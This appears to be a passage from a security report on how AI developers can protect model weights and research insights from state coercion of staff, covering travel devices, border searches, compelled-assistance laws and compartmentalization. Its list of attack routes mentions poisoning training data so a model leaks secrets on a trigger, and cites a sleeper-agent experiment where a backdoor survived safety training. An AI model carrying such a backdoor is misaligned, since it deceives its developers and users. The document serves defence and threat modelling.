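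Suspending access in advance also avoids the legal risk of cancelling a credential after a valid order has arrived. A suspension that starts automatically before every foreign trip is an ordinary precaution, and the engineer can truthfully tell officers that her access stopped before she left. She could carry a copy of the policy to show them.

### What American border officers can search

*Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), a directive from the US customs agency CBP, took effect on 1 January and covers travellers entering or leaving the country. Officers can look through a device by hand (a basic search) without any suspicion. To connect equipment that copies or analyses the contents (an advanced search), they need reasonable suspicion of a crime or a national security concern. If a traveller refuses to unlock a device, officers can keep it.

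These rules apply to citizens too. According to Cleary Gottlieb, five federal appeals courts have accepted searches without individual suspicion. Two district judges in New York have required a warrant, and the government has appealed one of those rulings.

Customs agents used these powers during an investigation to seize laptops from Huawei employees at Dallas-Fort Worth airport, and in 2026 a New York judge refused to exclude the evidence they found.

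According to Steptoe's *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, US border officers must disconnect a device from the network before they search it, and generally need a warrant or the traveller's consent to read data stored in the cloud. Other governments may not have these rules, and a traveller may be unable to tell whether officers have followed them. A developer should therefore assume that officers can open anything the device can access.

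### A clean trip, stage by stage

A clean travel device is a laptop or phone that a company issues for one trip and that has no company data or standing access. The engineer can unlock it whenever an officer asks and so avoid a confrontation.

| Stage | What the engineer and company do | What a state could still get |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | She reports her itinerary, and the company decides what she needs | Her laptop, token and normal access |
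| Day before departure | The company suspends her access, ends her open sessions and locks up her laptop and token | Her personal phone and accounts |
| Departure | She collects a blank laptop and phone with a temporary account | Those devices and the few files in the account |
| Abroad | She uses only the temporary account and calls the company at agreed times | Anything she writes or receives on the trip |
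| Return | She hands in the devices without connecting them to the office network | Whatever spyware on the devices has already recorded |
| Restoration | Two colleagues meet her in person before they restore her access | Her normal access, if she is still under pressure |

The traveler's temporary account should be new, should not receive mail forwarded from her usual email, and should expire when she returns. It might hold her slides, her bookings and a lawyer's phone number. If she needs another document, a colleague can send it, but should assume the local government will read it.

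The calls are mainly for her safety. If she misses one, the company can contact a lawyer or her consulate. Her access is already suspended, so protecting the weights doesn't depend on finding out whether she has been detained or has just missed a train. A call doesn't prove that she is free, so no call should restore her access.

Officers who have taken a device out of an engineer's sight may have installed spyware or altered the hardware. Inspecting the device could reveal that a state is interested in the company's staff, but a careful state may leave nothing an inspector can find. Destroying it is safer. At $1,000 for each set of devices, 300 trips a year would cost $300,000, far less than training a frontier model. The company should keep the device if a court or investigator may still have a claim to it.

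Restoring access is the weakest stage. Officers can release the engineer with instructions to act once she is home, and threaten her parents if she refuses. Once she has her own token and laptop back and is working from the right building, the company again depends on the second approver, the quorum and her willingness to report what happened.

A company can make it easier for a threatened engineer to speak up by asking every returning traveller the same questions in private and promising that nobody will lose their job for reporting a threat. If she reports one, the company can give her work that does not involve the weights. Under Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Reporting Requirements* (2026), staff at the American nuclear weapons laboratory must report, after a private trip abroad, any suspicious events and any unplanned interactions with foreign governments other than routine travel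 contacts.

### How access can leak around the procedure

The company can replace an engineer's work phone, but she may want to take her own, which may contain chats with colleagues, a work email account or an app that approves logins. BGR's *5 New Devices CBP Can Search When Entering The US* notes that American officers may also examine the contacts and messages stored on a SIM card. The names of her colleagues would help a state choose whom to approach next. Leaving the phone at home is the simplest solution, but it is hard to enforce on a family holiday. Keeping all work off personal phones helps on every trip, including those she forgets to report.

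A tablet that an engineer last used for work months ago may still be logged in to cloud services. Cleary Gottlieb advises travellers to sign out of web services and turn off automatic login and synchronization. The company should also end every session from its own servers, since travellers will forget some.

Many services issue recovery codes that let a user in if she loses her token. A code kept in a wallet or a personal password manager can replace the token in the safe. It can be even easier for an officer to make the engineer call the helpdesk, say she has lost her token and ask for a new login, so the helpdesk should refuse any reset for a suspended employee until she appears in person.

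A colleague who doesn't know the rules may send an internal file to a traveler's temporary account because the traveler needs it for a meeting. The company can set the account to reject attachments from internal addresses unless a security officer approves them.

The procedure also does nothing about what she remembers.

### Shatter Secrets

Some travellers need to carry confidential files. In 2018, two researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada proposed a way to carry an encrypted device that its owner cannot unlock until she has met several friends at her destination. Atwater and Goldberg, in *Shatter Secrets*, start with a secret *S*, which unlocks the traveller's main device, and use a second device to handle the shares:

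1. On the second device, she generates an encryption key *K*, splits *S* into shares by Shamir's method and encrypts each share with *K*.
2. She sends one encrypted share to each friend over a secure connection.
3. She erases *S* and the shares from both devices, but keeps *K*.
4. After crossing the border, she visits enough friends to make up the quorum. Each friend's phone passes a share to her second device by near-field communication (NFC), a radio link that works over a few centimetres.
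5. The second device decrypts the shares with *K* and recovers *S*.

Suppose she chooses five friends and a quorum of three. Officers who take both devices get *K* but no shares. Three friends who combine their shares without telling her still need *K* to read them.

Atwater and Goldberg chose NFC because it makes handing over a share remotely difficult. With remote release, officers might pretend to be the traveller on the phone, and friends tired of security warnings might approve a request without checking it. They also reject simpler schemes in which a friend releases a password after a text message or video call, because officers can send the message themselves or force the traveller to make the call.

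The scheme assumes that officers eventually let the traveller continue her journey, and works best if they believe she cannot unlock the device. Atwater and Goldberg want the software to make clear that she can't. If *S* is the password to a cloud service, she must also be unable to reset it by email, or officers can make her reset it.

Atwater and Goldberg acknowledge that officers might secretly copy the encrypted device and *K* before they let the traveler go. They would then need only the friends' shares, which they could demand from each friend in turn. Atwater and Goldberg hope the friends could rely on their rights as citizens against searches.

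A state determined to get a frontier model could exploit this dependence on the friends, because they all live at the destination. One state can therefore reach both the traveller and a full quorum, which breaks the placement rule for key holders. Officers could also follow her until she has met the third friend, then seize the unlocked device. She would face the same problem on the way home and need a second group of friends there. The scheme is therefore better suited to resisting a border search by officers who have limited time and must answer to a court.

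Atwater and Goldberg built a prototype Android app but reported no trial with travellers. According to Open Privacy's *Shatter Secrets*, the Canadian non-profit adopted the project in September 2018 and wanted to study it with journalists and activists in Iran, Venezuela and Zimbabwe. The project was still unfunded in 2019, after one grant proposal. For most trips, an AI developer would do better to issue travellers a device that holds nothing sensitive.

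### Duress codes and remote wiping

A duress code is a second PIN that makes a phone's data unrecoverable instead of unlocking the phone. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, has one. The phone's data is encrypted, and entering the code destroys keys needed to decrypt it. If those keys existed only in the phone's security chip, a copy of the storage that officers made earlier can't be decrypted either.

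American prosecutors are pursuing a criminal case over one of these codes. On 24 January 2025, officers at Atlanta's airport stopped Samuel Tunick, a US citizen returning from a holiday, and demanded the passcode to his phone. According to It's FOSS, a Homeland Security agent had circulated his name and photograph hours before he landed. The government alleges he gave the officers a duress PIN. When one of them entered it, the screen went blank and the phone appeared to restart.

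In November 2025, a grand jury indicted him under a law against destroying property, or taking any other action, to prevent the government from lawfully seizing it. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the data was related to an investigation. A magistrate judge held a hearing on 20 July 2026 about whether to exclude evidence from the search (Charles, 2026, *Atlanta Resident Facing Federal Charges for Using 'Duress Password' to Wipe Phone*). The case was still pending in late September.

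Tunick told 404 Media that the charges are meant to intimidate people (*‘The Government Hopes To Set a Precedent’*). The GrapheneOS Foundation says its data-wiping duress password is legal, according to TechSpot's *GrapheneOS says its data-wiping "duress" password is perfectly legal* (2026). But using the feature against an officer with a right to search can still be illegal, even if installing it is legal.

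Remillard (2026) argues in *What everyone is missing about Samuel Tunick and the GrapheneOS duress PIN* that the charge does not fit the technology. The law protects the government's custody or control of property, and he has found no allegation that Tunick damaged the phone itself. The PIN also leaves the encrypted data in place. A court could conclude that officers still had everything they had seized, even though they couldn't read it. It could also decide that permanently unreadable data is effectively destroyed, or that the words "any action" cover what Tunick did.

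Cleary Gottlieb warns that wiping a phone remotely carries the same risk. The law covers actions after a seizure as well as before it, so prosecutors might charge an administrator who sends a wipe command from the company's office. The command may not arrive if officers have already disconnected the phone. Suspending an account is probably safer legally than wiping a device, at least if the suspension began before the trip, because the data stays intact on the company's servers, where a court can still demand it.

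In a country without independent courts, a duress code could be even more dangerous. An officer who watches a phone erase itself will probably conclude that it held something valuable, and he still has the engineer in custody. The code increases *b* in the earlier calculation, his estimate of the chance that she can get the weights out. An engineer with a clean device has no reason to take this risk.

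### Current travel rules

Public institutions already use clean devices. In April 2025, The Irish Times' *EU issues US-bound staff with burner phones over spying fears* reported that the European Commission was giving some staff bound for the US burner phones and basic laptops, a measure it had traditionally reserved for trips to China. The Record's *EU confirms issuing ‘burner phones’ to top officials* quotes a spokesperson who denied that the Commission had recommended burner phones for US missions and attributed recent changes in its travel advice partly to a general rise in cyber threats. Neither article gives evidence of how well the devices worked.

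For AI developers, the SL5 draft puts the travel-reporting requirement in an access agreement that staff re-sign at least once a year. Staff from the middle grade up must also report foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues leave the details to a separate document on staff grades. Reporting alone would not stop an engineer from taking her token abroad, so the company has to make each report trigger an automatic suspension.

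Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict travel more tightly. At their fourth level, staff with access to insights need approval for some foreign trips, especially to high-risk destinations, and the company looks for unusual travel alongside other signs of insider risk. At the fifth, trips to risky places or events require a security review and senior approval, and the company may forbid some staff from going. It might also require staff to live on or next to the site. These measures are meant to protect insights, but many of the people they cover may also have access to weights.

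Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published rules on how employees with access to weights should travel. Anthropic's hardware login keys and its block on sensitive operations from unapproved networks could support such rules. Publishing a rule that suspends access on every foreign trip would take a developer little effort. Border officers would also know in advance that an engineer's laptop will probably not give them a way to reach the weights.

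### The cost to staff

Suppose that 50 people have access to a developer's weights and each spends four weeks a year abroad. Suspending their access during those trips would remove 200 person-weeks of access a year, or about four person-years. The loss of work would be smaller, because they would spend some of that time on holiday and could do other work during the rest.

Travel restrictions fall more heavily on engineers who emigrated, because they have more reason to travel and may have to leave their personal phones behind each time they visit their parents. If the company suspends access only for trips to countries it distrusts, it will single out employees by where their families live. Suspending everyone's access for every foreign trip is fairer, but an engineer who spends a weekend in Canada would also lose access.

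Requiring permission for private trips may also backfire. An engineer who expects a refusal has a reason to hide her trip, and if she does, she may travel with her access still active. A rule that lets her go anywhere but automatically suspends her access gives her less reason to hide the trip.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about whether strict security measures justified the harm they would do to productivity and company culture in a particular organization. Both sides generally accepted that strict security was needed and that it would do such harm.

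Suspending travellers' access and giving them clean devices are probably worthwhile for protecting weights, because these measures inconvenience a small group for a few weeks a year and remove the easiest way to exploit a detained engineer. Travel bans and on-site housing are much harder to justify on the same grounds. Once a company suspends an engineer's access, keeping her at home adds little protection for the weights during the trip, though it does protect her and what she knows.

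## Knowledge of storage, people and procedures

An engineer who arrives abroad with a blank laptop and no working account can still describe the systems she runs. Officers can ask her which building holds the backups and who approves requests for the weights. A state can use her answers to decide where to send its next order and whom to detain next, even though those answers won't decrypt anything.

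A company can make much of an engineer's knowledge of storage, people and procedures outdated, which it cannot do with her research know-how. Once the company moves a backup or fixes a flaw, what she knew about it is no longer accurate.

### What an engineer can describe

| What she knows | What a state could do with it | Who needs to know it |
|---|---|---|
| Where copies and backups of the weights are | Send officers to the building, or concentrate on a copy that the company guards less well | Storage engineers and the people who restore backups |
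| Which cloud accounts and sites hold them | Write an order to the cloud company that names the exact account | Infrastructure engineers, and whoever pays the bills |
| Who the approvers and key holders are | Choose whom to detain or threaten next | The approval software, and the people who call the key holders together |
| How emergency access works | Wait for a moment when fewer people have to agree | Engineers on call |
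| Which weaknesses the company has not repaired | Use one before the repair | The person repairing each one, and whoever sets the priorities |

Account details are useful to officers because legal orders have to be specific. An American search warrant, for example, must describe where officers will search and what they will take. Officers who know only that a developer rents machines from Amazon can't write a precise demand. If an engineer gives them the account and the region, the cloud company can find the files without asking the developer. The state would then have the encrypted files but not the key.

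A state saves even more work if it knows who holds the key shares. Suppose that five of a company's 200 technical staff hold shares and that any three of them form a quorum. A state that detained staff at random would have to detain about 100 people, on average, to get three key holders, while a state with a list of the holders would have to detain only three.

Developers have weaknesses they would rather not describe in public. For example, someone at Anthropic can presumably explain the caveats the company redacted from its August list of security controls.

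No single one of these facts is enough to get the weights, but an engineer who knows all of them can describe a complete route, including the company's weakest points. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers to reduce the number of people with complete knowledge of a research insight, and the same advice makes sense for knowledge of the systems.

### Laws that compel an explanation

Under Article 18 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, usually called the Budapest Convention, an order to produce data covers only stored data in a person's possession or control, so an engineer with an empty laptop may have nothing to produce.

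Under Article 19(4), member countries must let their authorities order people to provide the information needed for a search, as far as is reasonable. This applies to "any person who has knowledge about the functioning of the computer system" or about the measures that protect its data.

The convention's explanatory report specifically mentions system administrators. The drafters thought the power to compel help would benefit businesses too, because investigators who get no help might occupy a company's premises for a long time. They added that a legal order may release an administrator from a contractual duty of confidentiality. An engineer's non-disclosure agreement is therefore unlikely to justify a refusal.

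The Cybercrime Convention Committee reviewed replies from 74 of the 75 member countries in *Assessing Article 19 Budapest Convention on the search and seizure* (2024) and found that countries have put the article into practice very unevenly. Many countries' laws cover mainly the owners and users of a system, and often its administrators or other IT staff. The committee considers this too narrow, because other people may have useful knowledge. In Cyprus, authorities can ask administrators to cooperate but cannot force them.

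Other national laws allow almost exactly the questioning that an AI developer would fear. Japanese authorities can require someone to explain how a computer system is put together, what each machine does and where to find the storage media they want to seize. Belgian law covers a system's configuration and protection as well as its encryption keys. According to the Cybercrime Convention Committee, Bulgaria obliges everyone to tell investigators everything they know when questioned.

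The United Nations General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention on 24 December 2024. Article 28(4), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, closely follows the Budapest wording. It adds knowledge of networks and their components, and it covers information needed to seize and copy data as well as to search for it.

The UN convention needs 40 ratifications and is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports three ratifications and 96 signatures as of 4 December. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. China and Russia, which do not belong to the Budapest Convention, have signed, as has the United Kingdom. India signed in September, and the United States has not signed. Countries can sign until 31 December, according to UNODC,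 the UN office responsible for the treaty.

During the negotiations, the digital rights group EFF (2024) objected that Article 28(4) could encourage authorities to bypass a company and threaten individual employees with prosecution. The employees might then have to help defeat "credentials, encryption, and just-in-time approvals" without their employer's knowledge. Developers use this kind of approval to control access to weights. The article's wording is narrower, since it requires people to provide information, not to break into anything. EFF gave a more convincing example in July 2024, in which an engineer has to disclose an unpatched security flaw.

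A state can already question people on its own territory if its law allows it. The treaty would require more countries to have such a law and to help each other collect electronic evidence of serious crimes.

### Australia's assistance orders

Orders under section 3LA of the Australian Government's *Crimes Act 1914* (2025) go further than either treaty article. They can require "any information or assistance" that is reasonable and necessary for police to access data, according to the text published by the legal database AustLII. An engineer might therefore have to explain a system and then help the police use it.

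The magistrate must be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the computer holds or gives access to evidence. The person must also know about the computer, its network or the measures that protect its data, and must belong to one of several groups. These include the owner's contractors, anyone who has used the computer, and anyone who "is or was a system administrator", including an administrator who has since changed jobs.

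The order can cover data accessible from the computer as well as data stored on it. If police find a laptop in a Sydney office that can open a storage system in California, they might argue that an engineer must explain how to reach that system. The Act also does not prevent police in the same investigation from using her answers when they carry out an account takeover warrant, which lets them take control of somebody's online account.

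The engineer may have no chance to object before an order is made. In August 2018 a magistrate in South Australia made a section 3LA order about a seized Samsung phone without hearing from the man it named. A judge later held the order invalid, and in 2021 that ruling was under appeal in the Federal Court of Australia.

### Limits on compelled explanation

The Budapest Convention's powers can be used only in specific criminal investigations. This is a weak limit, because the investigation can concern any offence for which there is electronic evidence. A state that wanted to ask about weights could open an inquiry into a developer's taxes, its handling of personal data or its use of copyrighted books. Domestic law would determine whether the investigators could pass an engineer's answers to an intelligence service.

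Keeping the data centre or the engineer outside the investigating country may help more. Article 19 covers searches of computers in the investigating country's own territory, so it does not oblige that country to make an engineer describe a data centre abroad, though national laws can go further than the convention requires. If the investigating country instead asks the engineer's home country to question her, the home country can refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security.

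She can also argue that a question is unreasonable. The explanatory report gives the example of a password that would expose other users' data, and suggests that it may be enough to give investigators the data they want in readable form. An engineer could likewise offer the specific records an investigation needs instead of describing the whole storage system. This might persuade a judge if the records are actually what the investigators want.

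The right against self-incrimination lets people refuse to give answers that could help convict them of a crime. An engineer who has done nothing wrong cannot invoke it to avoid describing her employer's backups, because the description would not incriminate her. The German rule that the Cybercrime Convention Committee cites applies specifically to people who are not suspects, and can oblige them to say what they know about how a system works.

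A suspect may therefore have a stronger right to silence than an innocent witness. American prosecutors can also take away a witness's right to silence by granting her immunity, which stops them from using her answers against her. If she still refuses to answer, a judge can jail her for contempt. The company itself cannot invoke the right, which American law gives only to individuals.

A judge can keep a trade secret out of the public record, but this does not protect the secret from a government that wants it. In a country without independent courts, an engineer may have nobody to hear these arguments.

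### Kerckhoffs's principle

A state can make people explain a system, so the system's designers should assume the state already knows how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs gave military cryptographers this advice in 1883, writing that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should do no harm if the enemy captured it. Only the key should have to stay secret, and users should be able to change it whenever they like.

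The principle works well for encrypted weights. Suppose an engineer tells officers where the file is, that the company encrypted it with AES, and that a quorum of 3 of 5 controls the master key. They can copy the file, but they still face 2²⁵⁶ possible data keys, as many as before she spoke. She could help them read the weights only if she could point to an unencrypted copy or a stored key.

A building's location is a much weaker secret than a cryptographic key. If a company keeps its offline backup at one of 20 sites, guessing the right one is about as hard as guessing a key of log₂ 20 = 4.3 bits, and a state could check all 20. Moving the backup also takes far longer than changing a key, and data centres are hard to hide because they need planning permission and a lot of electricity.

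A state gains more from knowing where a backup or running machine is than from knowing how a cipher works, because officers can go there and seize the backup or attack the machine. A developer should therefore choose its sites as if their addresses were public, which in practice means choosing the country carefully.

The names of key holders are even harder to keep secret, because encryption can't hide who they are. But a company can arrange its key holders so that no state can reach a quorum of them. Then a state that learns all their names still can't gather enough shares to get the weights. IANA publishes the names of the people who hold credentials for the internet's root key, so at least one important key system works without keeping names secret.

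Choosing approvers at random, as suggested earlier, also makes a list of their names less useful. Suppose the software picks one of 30 approvers after each request arrives. A state that knows all 30 names and controls one approver has a 1 in 30 chance that the software will pick him. The names would also be hard to keep secret. An engineer who files 20 requests a year would come across about 15 of the 30 approvers in her first year and about 26 within three years.

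These arrangements protect the weights better than they protect the key holders. A state that has the list of key holders can still threaten one's parents, even if her share is useless by itself. A developer should therefore keep the list private, but design the system so that it stays secure if the list leaks. Keeping the list private is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, which doesn't require anyone to publish secrets that slow an attacker down.

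The principle also assumes that the key cannot be bypassed. An unrepaired flaw may allow a bypass, and until the company fixes it, the security of the weights depends partly on everyone who knows about the flaw keeping it secret.

### Which knowledge expires

Some of what an engineer knows goes out of date without any effort. On-call rotas change every week or so, and the company cancels her credentials when she leaves. Other details, such as internal network addresses and the names of storage areas, last for years only because changing them by hand breaks the programs that use them. If software assigns a new address each time it rebuilds a service, and programs look up the current one in a directory, an address an engineer remembers soon stops working.

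Changing details this way takes engineering time and occasionally causes failures. It does not replace access controls, because a state that gets into the directory can look up the new addresses.

The company can limit how many people know facts that change slowly. A storage engineer has to know that an offline backup exists and how to request a restoration, but not the address of the vault. The person who repairs one flaw doesn't need a list of the others. Key holders who contribute to a threshold decryption from their own desks may never have to meet, so only the two or three people who coordinate them need all the names.

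An engineer who never learned something can truthfully say so, and the company's access records may support her. But the coordinators become obvious targets if a state finds out who they are. Restricting knowledge also slows repairs and leaves fewer people able to notice that a backup is missing or that two key holders have moved to the same country.

Some knowledge lasts whatever the company does. A former employee will remember the addresses of the main data centres and the general design of the approval system. She may also remember which colleague has debts, whose parents live abroad and which team approves requests without reading them. The company can correct the careless team, but it can't change a colleague's family, so it should consider such ties when it chooses approvers and key holders.

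### An engineer questioned a month after leaving

Suppose an infrastructure engineer leaves a developer on 30 September and later visits her parents abroad. On 30 October, officers question her as a witness in an investigation of her former employer, and she answers everything as fully as she can.

| What she tells them | Its value after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Her old login details | None, because the company cancelled them on her last day |
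| The on-call rota | Out of date, though most of the same people still take turns |
| How the emergency account works | Still correct, but the account cannot read weights |
| Twelve unrepaired weaknesses | About three are still open |
| The names of 26 approvers | Mostly correct, but the software picks at random |
| The names of two of the five key holders | Correct |
| Where the offline backup is | Nothing, because she never knew |
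| The addresses of the main data centres | Correct, and probably public already |

The figure for weaknesses assumes that the company repairs half of its open flaws every two weeks, which leaves 12 × 0.5^(30/14) = 2.7 of the 12 after 30 days. Companies tend to make the easy repairs first, so the three or so flaws that the state may learn about are probably the hardest to fix.

The identities of the two key holders are the most serious disclosure. Their two shares don't meet the quorum of three, and the state may not be able to reach either of them. But the company can't quickly undo the disclosure. Even if it replaced both holders and refreshed the shares, officers might still threaten the original two.

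The outcome would be much worse at a company that had let her learn everything and changed nothing when she left. The officers would know who all five key holders were and where the backup was kept. If the emergency account could read weights, they would also know which employees could use it to release the model alone.

Her former employer can't require her to report her travel unless she agreed to that before leaving the company, and she has no access left to suspend. It can tell departing staff that it wants to know if a government questions them about their old job, and that its lawyers will still help them if that happens. If she calls, the company can warn the two key holders and prioritize fixing the three remaining flaws.

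She may not be able to call, since a court can order a witness to keep quiet and officers can threaten her. The company should therefore make the changes whenever someone with this kind of knowledge leaves, without waiting for a warning. In a large infrastructure team, somebody may leave every month, and a monthly schedule would then be simpler.

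## Algorithmic secrets and the limits of dividing knowledge

A good training method stays useful after the company that developed it moves its backups or replaces its staff. If an engineer knows how to train a model with a third less computing power, the method will still work after she leaves, and it may work just as well on a foreign government's machines.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort such algorithmic insights by when developers use them. Some, such as a new architecture or a better way to filter data, improve a model before or during training. Some improve a trained model at little cost, for example by training it further on people's ratings of its answers. Others make a finished model faster or cheaper to run.

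### Why an insight is hard to lock up

A one-page description of a training method has about 500 words and takes up about three kilobytes. A terabyte of weights is more than 300 million times larger. An engineer could read the page aloud to an officer in a little over three minutes, but reading out the weights at the same rate would take more than 2,000 years. With outgoing data limited to 100 kB/s, sending the weights would take almost four months, and sending the page would take 0.03 seconds.

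Some of the most valuable insights are shorter still. In 2022 the developers of a model called Chinchilla showed that, for a fixed amount of computing power, training a smaller model on more data than had been usual gave better results, a finding that fits in one sentence. Experts at a RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the architecture of most language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or party conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect.

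Other secrets are too long to memorize, such as a complete training pipeline, which may need tens of thousands of lines of code. An engineer could still explain how the pipeline is organized and which parts made the most difference. She could also describe what her team tried without success, which would save a rival from repeating the failed experiments.

More people have to know a developer's algorithmic insights than need access to its weights, since a researcher has to understand a method to improve it, and the engineers who run it also need to know a good deal about it. The method then spreads into code, design documents, slides and chat messages. The company can delete some of these copies when an employee leaves, but she will still remember the method.

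### How RAND studied the threat

Ten experts attended the two-day RAND workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed in writing. They judged whether attackers of each class could use each route to an insight, and how well defences would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues turned the ratings into scores and compared attack with defence to find security levels that were too weak or too strict. They also interviewed eight experts individually, read published cases and collected comments on a draft.

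The study lists 44 attack routes, 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights. The six new ones are mostly ways to get a small amount of information:

- watching or listening from outside a building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder at a screen
- drawing out secrets in a seemingly innocent conversation
- obtaining what former employees know
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks insights when it meets a trigger

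For the last of these, the study cites an Anthropic experiment with a similar hidden trigger. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Compulsion falls under extortion, which RAND had already listed as a way to steal model weights. The threats can be physical, legal or financial, and can be directed at an employee's relatives. An attacker may also create a threat by persuading an employee to break a minor rule and then telling her she has committed a serious crime.

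Workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence (spying through people) above every other kind of threat. Only three of the 20 specialized in it, so the ranking doesn't simply reflect specialists' views. The participants also judged that even amateurs could exploit some routes, including former employees and careless handling of passwords.

These are informed opinions, not measurements of how often insights leak. Only one participant is listed as an expert in AI research, although researchers probably know best which secrets matter and how much they need to share. The study also cites an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments instead, so it is hard to judge how closely the experts agreed.

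### From need-to-know to sealed compartments

As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose dividing insights into compartments, each open only to a named group of people. Their example is a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe that cuts the cost of training, and she needs to know how its efficiency depends on the data.

The table follows her request through the five levels. The last column asks what Dr. Chen could tell officers who compelled her to talk.

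| Level | How she gets her answer | What she could tell a state |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| 1 | She logs in and reads the recipe in the other team's files | The recipe, and anything else she has looked up |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's methods |
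| 3 | A member of the other compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the company logs the transfer | How the data affects efficiency, and her own team's methods |
| 4 | Two people in the other compartment approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark unique to her | Much the same as at level 3 |
| 5 | An administrator passes on her request, and a security officer checks the answer | Much the same, but not who works in the other compartment |

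Dr. Chen has the least to disclose from level 3 onwards, but the largest improvement comes at level 2, when she stops reading other teams' recipes. That step requires no special equipment, only managers who ask what a colleague needs before sharing a document. It is also easy to undo, because it depends on habit and a helpful colleague can send her the file.

Level 3 formalizes the practice by giving each compartment a codeword, a list of members and its own non-disclosure agreement. Software enforces the list and raises an alert when someone requests material from a compartment for the first time. If a state sent an engineer back to work to collect more secrets, the engineer would have to leave a trail of requests.

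At level 4, each compartment encrypts its files with separate keys. The operating system also tracks every copy or extract and keeps it out of unauthorized places. These controls help greatly against a hacker or an engineer ordered to copy files, but they have no effect on what an engineer says under interrogation.

Level 4 also includes canary traps, which are slightly altered versions of a recipe given to different people. If one version turns up elsewhere, the company can tell who had it. A hidden mark in a document disappears when an engineer retells the contents in her own words, but an odd parameter value might survive. To recognize that value, the company would need to see the rival's recipe, and a state is unlikely to publish one. The company also has to keep its own staff from running an altered recipe by mistake.

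At level 5, the most sensitive compartments are in separate, shielded buildings, and each person there works in only one compartment. Data moves between compartments on removable drives, with two people present. Anyone who transfers to another compartment needs a formal review and may have to wait through a cooling-off period. The wait gives her old knowledge time to lose some of its value, but she then knows the contents of two compartments, even if her access list shows only one.

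### Why a compartment is not a key share

Someone who obtains two of five compartments of algorithmic secrets could learn a lot, because many insights are useful on their own, whereas two shares of a 3-of-5 key reveal nothing about the key.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance in language models about every eight months. That is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. Suppose that a developer's gain over one year came from ten equally good ideas that work independently, two in each of five compartments. A state that learned the contents of *m* compartments could then train an equally good model with

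0.5^(0.3*m*)

times the computing power it would otherwise have needed. The savings on a training run that would have cost $1 billion are as follows.

| Number obtained | Saving from compartments | Result with shares of a 3-of-5 key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $188 million | Nothing |
| 2 | $340 million | Nothing |
| 3 | $464 million | The whole key |
| 5 | $646 million | The whole key |

The first compartment of secrets an attacker obtains saves the most money, because each later one reduces costs that are already lower. Compelling one engineer can therefore be worthwhile even if she knows only a fifth of the company's secrets.

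A key share normally has one holder, while everyone in a compartment knows much the same things. Suppose again that a state has a 5 percent chance of obtaining any given person's secrets in a year, and that these events are independent. If each of the five compartments has 40 members, the chance that the state obtains the secrets of at least one member of a given compartment is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 percent. The chance that it does so in all five is about 50 percent, compared with a 0.12 percent chance of obtaining enough shares to use a 3-of-5 key.

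Smaller compartments greatly reduce the risk of losing everything. If each has five members, the chance that the state reaches all five compartments falls to 0.06 percent. But the state still has a 72 percent chance of reaching at least one of the 25 people, and so of getting something useful.

A company also can't refresh compartmentalized knowledge the way it can refresh key shares. If a state learns how to stabilize a training run, the company can only try to find a better method.

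A company can use a closely guarded computer to combine key shares, but a person usually has to combine research. A research director who chooses the methods for the next model has to know at least what each does and whether it conflicts with the others, so a state would learn more from her than from anyone inside a single compartment. The level 5 rule against working in more than one top compartment would prevent this, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

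Software could combine some of the compartments' work. Each compartment could submit tested code that a protected machine assembles only when a training run starts, so that no person has to read all of it. But if the run fails because two methods interfere with each other, an engineer who has to find out why will probably need to understand both.

### Research divided between countries

Ideas that are useless without one another would behave more like key shares. Some companies have relied on this when they placed research in countries whose laws they did not trust to protect it.

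In *Conducting R&D in Countries With Weak Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, Zhao (2006) tried to explain why multinational companies were opening research labs in China and India despite the risk of imitation. Zhao interviewed researchers and managers at labs in Beijing and Shanghai in the summer of 2002, including those of Microsoft, IBM and Intel.

Staff at these labs seemed relaxed about theft. Some thought imitators lacked the years of in-house expertise needed to copy their work. Others thought the pieces were not worth stealing. Intel's lab, for example, wrote basic software that ran only on Intel chips. Companies usually combined the results into a product at headquarters, and might move a project out of China as it got close to becoming one.

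Zhao describes the reasoning with a model of two technologies. Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be what each is worth alone, and *W* the extra value of having both. If imitators copy them with independent probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the company's expected loss is

*p*₁*V*₁ + *p*₂*V*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*W*.

Suppose each technology is worth 10 alone and the two together are worth 100, so *W*, the extra value of having both, is 80. Suppose each has a 5 percent risk of imitation at home and a 50 percent risk abroad. The expected loss is 30 if the company develops both abroad, 7.5 if it develops one in each country and 1.2 if it keeps both at home. Splitting the work avoids most of the expected loss from developing both abroad, while the company still benefits from cheaper researchers there. A perfect key share is the extreme case, in which each part alone is worth nothing.

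*Doing R&D in Countries with Weak IPR Protection* (Zhao, 2004), an earlier version of the study, tested whether companies behave this way. It examined about 227,000 patents from 1,567 American companies, 227 of which had developed at least one patent in a country with weak protection. It counted how many of each patent's later citations came from the same company, since a high number is a sign that the invention was mainly useful inside that company.

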